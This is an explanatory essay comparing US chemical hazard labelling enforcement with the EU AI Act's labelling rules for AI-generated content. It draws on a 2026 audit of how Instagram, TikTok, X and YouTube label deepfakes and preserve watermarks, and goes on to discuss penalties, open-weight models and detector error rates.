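American employers have had to label hazardous chemicals since the 1980s, and many still fail to do it properly. OSHA's hazard communication standard, which covers labels, safety data sheets and training, was the agency's third most cited rule in 2011, according to Boelhouwer and colleagues. It has ranked second in each of the years below. The figures come from Claims Journal (2018), Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final ‘Top 10’ data for FY 2025* and Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Releases Top 10 Most-Cited Workplace Safety Standards* (2026).

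| Fiscal year | Hazard communication violations | Fall protection violations (ranked first) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, preliminary | 4,552 | 7,270 |
| 2025, final | 3,010 | 6,992 |
| 2026, preliminary | 1,961 | 4,041 |

Hazard communication violations have fallen by more than half since 2018, but this doesn't show that employers have improved. All ten of the most cited standards had fewer violations in 2026 than in 2025, so OSHA may have carried out fewer inspections or issued fewer citations. The 2026 count is also incomplete. EHS Today's *Top 10 OSHA Violations of 2026* (2026) notes that it covers October 2025 to August 2026 and leaves out state-run agencies.

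One of those state agencies, Minnesota OSHA, cited employers 475 times in fiscal 2025 under its hazard communication and right-to-know rules, more than twice as often as under any other standard. According to J. J. Keller's *Small employers rack up the most HazCom violations* (2026), employers with fewer than 20 staff had the most federal violations in fiscal 2025, and building contractors had the most among those small employers.

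None of these counts gives the share of employers who break the rule, and a citation may be for missing training rather than a missing label. But they do show that inspectors can still find thousands of violations a year even when a duty is old, clear and well known.

### The EU's code and its penalties

In the EU's AI rules, Article 50 is binding, while the Code of Practice and its icons are voluntary. In the chemical system, a government chooses whether to adopt the GHS, and companies must then obey. Article 50 already applies in every member state, so a company chooses only whether to comply by following the Code or in some other way.

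The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, which should make enforcement more predictable and reduce paperwork. The Commission also planned to publish a list of signatories in July 2026, so that companies could advertise their commitment. Someone still has to check the labels of the companies that sign.

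Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines for breaking Article 50 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a travel agency with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. The Digital Services Act covers the largest platforms instead and allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, but labelling is only one of the measures they may use to reduce risks under that law.

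### The September 2026 audit

Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026, just after Article 50 began to apply. They searched each platform from new accounts, using 20 keywords. Fifteen, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", related to subjects like elections and public security, and five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", related to AI. After removing duplicates and older posts, they had 10,722 posts.

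On average, 9% of the posts found through the sensitive keywords had an AI label. The share was 19% on Instagram, 11% on TikTok, 5% on YouTube and 1% on X. These figures don't show which platform labels best, because nobody knows how many of the posts were AI-generated.

To find out how many labels were missing, three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They judged 177 to be at least partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those to be deepfakes. Of the 43 deepfakes found through the sensitive keywords, only 14 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels.

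The number of posts is small, so the 95% Wilson confidence interval is wide, from about 20% to 47%. The researchers also counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. It's hard to tell which way this biases the result, because five posts in which they found no clear signs had an AI label.

Labels were more common on posts found through the AI keywords, where viewers needed them least. Someone who writes "madewithai" in a caption is already disclosing AI use and has little reason to remove a mark from the file. Across the whole sample, 58% of AI-made or computer-rendered posts had a platform label or other visible disclosure. Among those found through the sensitive keywords, the rate was 20% to 50%, depending on the platform.

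Some labels were also hard to find. In the full collection, 40% of the labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description. All the labels on TikTok and X were directly visible.

### Test uploads and lost marks

On 21 September the researchers tested whether the platforms labelled AI-made files. They tried to make a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street with each of ten popular tools. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. They posted these from an empty account and checked for a label after 24 hours.

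The last column of the table gives the results of an earlier test that Mantzarlis published at Indicator in 2026, as Rijsbosch and colleagues summarize them.

| Platform | Uploads labelled, September 2026 | Share | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% | 14% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% | About a third |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% | Not tested |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% | About half |
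| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% | |

Missing marks explain few of the platforms' failures to label uploads. Fifteen of the 17 files had a machine-readable mark that free checking tools could find, and the other two, from Luma, had only a visible watermark. Excluding Luma's seven uploads, the platforms labelled 34 of 52, so they missed about a third of the uploads with a readable mark. They labelled every upload from Google's Gemini but only one of seven from Kling AI, a Chinese video generator. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files, even though these had Content Credentials and TikTok supports that standard.

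The researchers then downloaded their posts where they could and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original marks, except the signals that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools look for. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

A person can download a labelled clip from Instagram and post it elsewhere without meaning to deceive anyone, and the copy may carry no mark that the next platform can read. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that labels stay with content when people reshare it. Few platforms seem to keep the label attached once a file leaves their app.

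### What earlier audits can't tell us

Many social media platforms did not label AI content when labelling was voluntary in most of the world. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* examined the policies of 40 platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds had rules about AI content, and 18 of the 40 labelled it.

Several researchers measured how often labels appeared. Rijsbosch and colleagues review two audits by the non-profit AI Forensics, and studies by Kuipers and by DiResta and Goldstein.

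| Audit | Content examined | What counted | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiResta and Goldstein, early 2024 | 120 popular Facebook pages with many AI images | Platform labels | None |
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI content in top search results for ordinary hashtags | Labels and AI hashtags | About half on TikTok, under a quarter on Instagram |
| AI Forensics, August 2025 | Posts from TikTok accounts that use AI agents | Labels and captions | Under half, with only 1% labelled by TikTok itself |
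| Kuipers, 2025 | Posts with AI hashtags | Platform labels | 52% on YouTube Shorts, 38% on TikTok |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Deepfakes found through sensitive keywords | Platform labels | 33% |

The studies in this table selected posts and counted disclosure differently, so their results are not evidence that labelling rose until 2025 and then fell. Kuipers looked at posts whose creators had already added an AI hashtag. AI Forensics counted such hashtags as disclosure, but Rijsbosch and colleagues did not. The 2024 study probably found no labels because Meta had not introduced them yet.

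The two upload tests are easier to compare. Mantzarlis used files from Meta, Google and OpenAI. In September 2026 Instagram labelled all five of its files from those companies, so it has very probably improved since the earlier test. TikTok labelled three of five and YouTube one of two, which are too few files to tell whether either platform has improved.

The 2026 audit does not measure the effect of the law either. Nobody ran the same audit in July, just before the duty began. Older AI tools still had until December to add their marks, and YouTube had introduced a new detection system in May. Above all, the researchers tested platforms, and Article 50 puts no duty on platforms that merely pass on other people's posts.

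### Evidence from China

China should offer a better test because its rules bind platforms as well as AI companies. By 2025, it was the only country that required labels nationwide on every type of AI content in any public online space, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content*. But the 2026 audit provides only indirect evidence about the Chinese rules, because none of the four platforms it covered operates in mainland China.

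Kling AI and the video editor CapCut, both owned by Chinese companies, put metadata in their files and a visible watermark on the picture, as Chinese law requires. Of the seven American tools in the test, only Gemini did both. This fits the idea that legal requirements change what companies build, but two tools are too few to prove it, and companies also use visible watermarks as advertising.

The marks helped viewers outside China much less. Besides the six missed uploads from Kling AI, X failed to label either of CapCut's files. A government can make its own companies mark their output, but foreign viewers benefit only if foreign platforms look for the mark. Repeating the upload test on Douyin and WeChat, which must check for these marks by law, would show how much that duty adds.

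### When does disclosure pay?

A creator who cares only about audience will compare the cost of the label with the expected cost of leaving it off. If the label loses $L$ units of audience, the chance of being caught without it is $q$ and the penalty is $P$, disclosure pays when

$$qP > L \quad\text{or}\quad P > \frac{L}{q}$$

If a label costs 10 units and the chance of being caught without one is one in three, the penalty has to exceed 30 units to make labelling the cheaper choice. The required penalty rises quickly as the chance of being caught falls.

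| Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 15 units |
| 1 in 3 | 30 units |
| 1 in 10 | 100 units |
| 1 in 50 | 500 units |

Many platforms respond to an unlabelled fake by adding the label themselves. In this example, the creator then loses at most the same 10 units, and less if most of the audience has already seen the post. A creator who expects nothing worse does better by not disclosing, since there is always some chance of escaping the label. Meta's new measures against accounts that repeatedly leave the label off are a real penalty, because a creator can lose the audience for later posts too.

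The 10 units are an assumption, but labels probably do hurt creators. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and by Carney, Riveros and Tully, which found that engagement can decline when content carries an AI label. In the 2026 news experiment by Prajod and colleagues, readers were less willing to subscribe after seeing a disclosure, especially a detailed one. The harm must vary a great deal. An artist known for AI animation may lose nothing, while someone selling "candid" travel photographs could lose most of their followers.

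One in three probably overstates the chance of catching people who don't disclose. The audit's 33% appears to include labels that creators added themselves, and across Instagram and TikTok about 40% of labels came from creators. If the same share holds for the 14 labelled deepfakes, the platforms caught only about 8 of the 37 whose creators hadn't disclosed them. With a chance of 22 or 23%, the penalty would have to exceed about 45 units.

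The maximum fine may be large enough to deter a business, but the chance of getting one may be too small. Suppose labelling an AI-generated picture of a beach costs a travel agency €1,000 in bookings. Even if the agency expected the maximum fine of €60,000 for leaving the label off, labelling would save it money only if the chance of a fine was above 1 in 60. National authorities would have to check many small advertisers to make that chance believable. Higher fines could make up for fewer checks, but they would also encourage nervous publishers to label everything, as Californian businesses did under Proposition 65.

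### People who want to deceive

Critics of compulsory labelling are right that fraudsters will not label forged videos just because a law requires it. This is a serious weakness, since these are the videos people most need to know about.

Compulsory marking can still expose some people who set out to deceive, because the generator adds the mark automatically. Someone who makes a fake on impulse may not know the mark is there, or may not bother to remove it. A determined forger can use a tool that adds no mark, strip the metadata, or film the video as it plays on another screen. So marking should work better against careless deception than professional deception, and a platform shouldn't imply to viewers that it handles both.

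Governments can also put pressure on the services that deceivers need. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* describes how MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-made pornography, shut down in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider. The US Congress had recently passed a law against publishing intimate deepfakes without consent. Losing the provider stopped a site that would have ignored a labelling rule, although the timing doesn't prove that the law was responsible.

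### Private users

Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the AI Act's exemption for personal, non-professional use could cover a large share of the people who post AI content. Chemical law has a similar gap, since nobody checks whether people at home have poured bleach into lemonade bottles, but suppliers must still label the bleach they sell. Likewise, AI providers must mark files no matter who is using the tool.

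Platforms can cover much of the rest through their own terms. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require users to label some realistic AI content, with no exemption for hobbyists, and the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to enforce their terms. But the terms cover little on X or for still images on Instagram. Legal scholars cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues also doubt that a missing AI Act disclosure alone would oblige a platform to remove a post.

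### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. If separate software adds the watermark after the model has made the picture, a user can delete that software, and no provider can detect the deletion.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove the legal duty. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not systems covered by Article 50. Developers can also train a model to include the watermark in every picture it makes. Removing that watermark takes more skill than deleting a separate program that adds one. Further training can still weaken it, and copies of older models without any watermark will stay in circulation regardless of the law.

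Open-weight models are therefore the strongest reason not to treat a missing mark as evidence that a picture is genuine. They give less reason to abandon marking, because many people use ready-made apps from large companies. Of the ten popular tools in the upload test, eight left a machine-readable mark in files that at least one platform then failed to label.

### Detection errors

If a post has no mark, a platform has to guess from its content whether AI made it. When AI content is rare, even a fairly good detector will get many of its labels wrong. Suppose a detector finds 90% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 6% of human-made ones. In a feed of 1,000 posts, 250 of them made by AI, it would attach 225 correct labels and 45 wrong ones, so one label in six would be wrong. If AI had made only 20 of the posts, it would attach 18 correct labels and about 59 wrong ones.

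Reading marks is much less likely than using a detector to mislabel human work, because human-made files seldom contain an AI mark. It can still happen, as it did to photographers whom Meta mislabelled in 2024. This is a good reason to treat marks and detector results differently, as YouTube does by letting uploaders correct labels that come from its own detectors. But a deceiver can remove such a label as easily as an honest photographer can. A platform could ask for the original camera file before removing a label from a post about a topic such as an election.

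### Duties on providers and platforms

All these problems are easier to solve if the main duties fall on AI providers and platforms instead of on the people who post. These companies are far fewer than their users, regulators know where to find the companies, and company software can apply a rule to every file. The EU requires providers to add marks, but none of its rules clearly requires platforms to keep the marks, read them and show a label.

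American chemical law forbids an employer to remove or deface the label on an incoming container of a hazardous chemical unless it immediately marks the container with the required information. A similar rule would suit platforms, and would ban them from stripping an AI mark from a file without attaching a new one. TikTok already attaches one when it labels a post, so the technology exists. A platform concerned that metadata can reveal a user's name or location could delete those details and keep the part about AI.

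Such a duty would also be easy to check. OSHA has to send inspectors to building sites one at a time, but Rijsbosch and colleagues needed only 17 files, four platforms and a day's wait to find out which marks the platforms read. A regulator could repeat their test every month with new tools, without warning, and publish the results for each platform.
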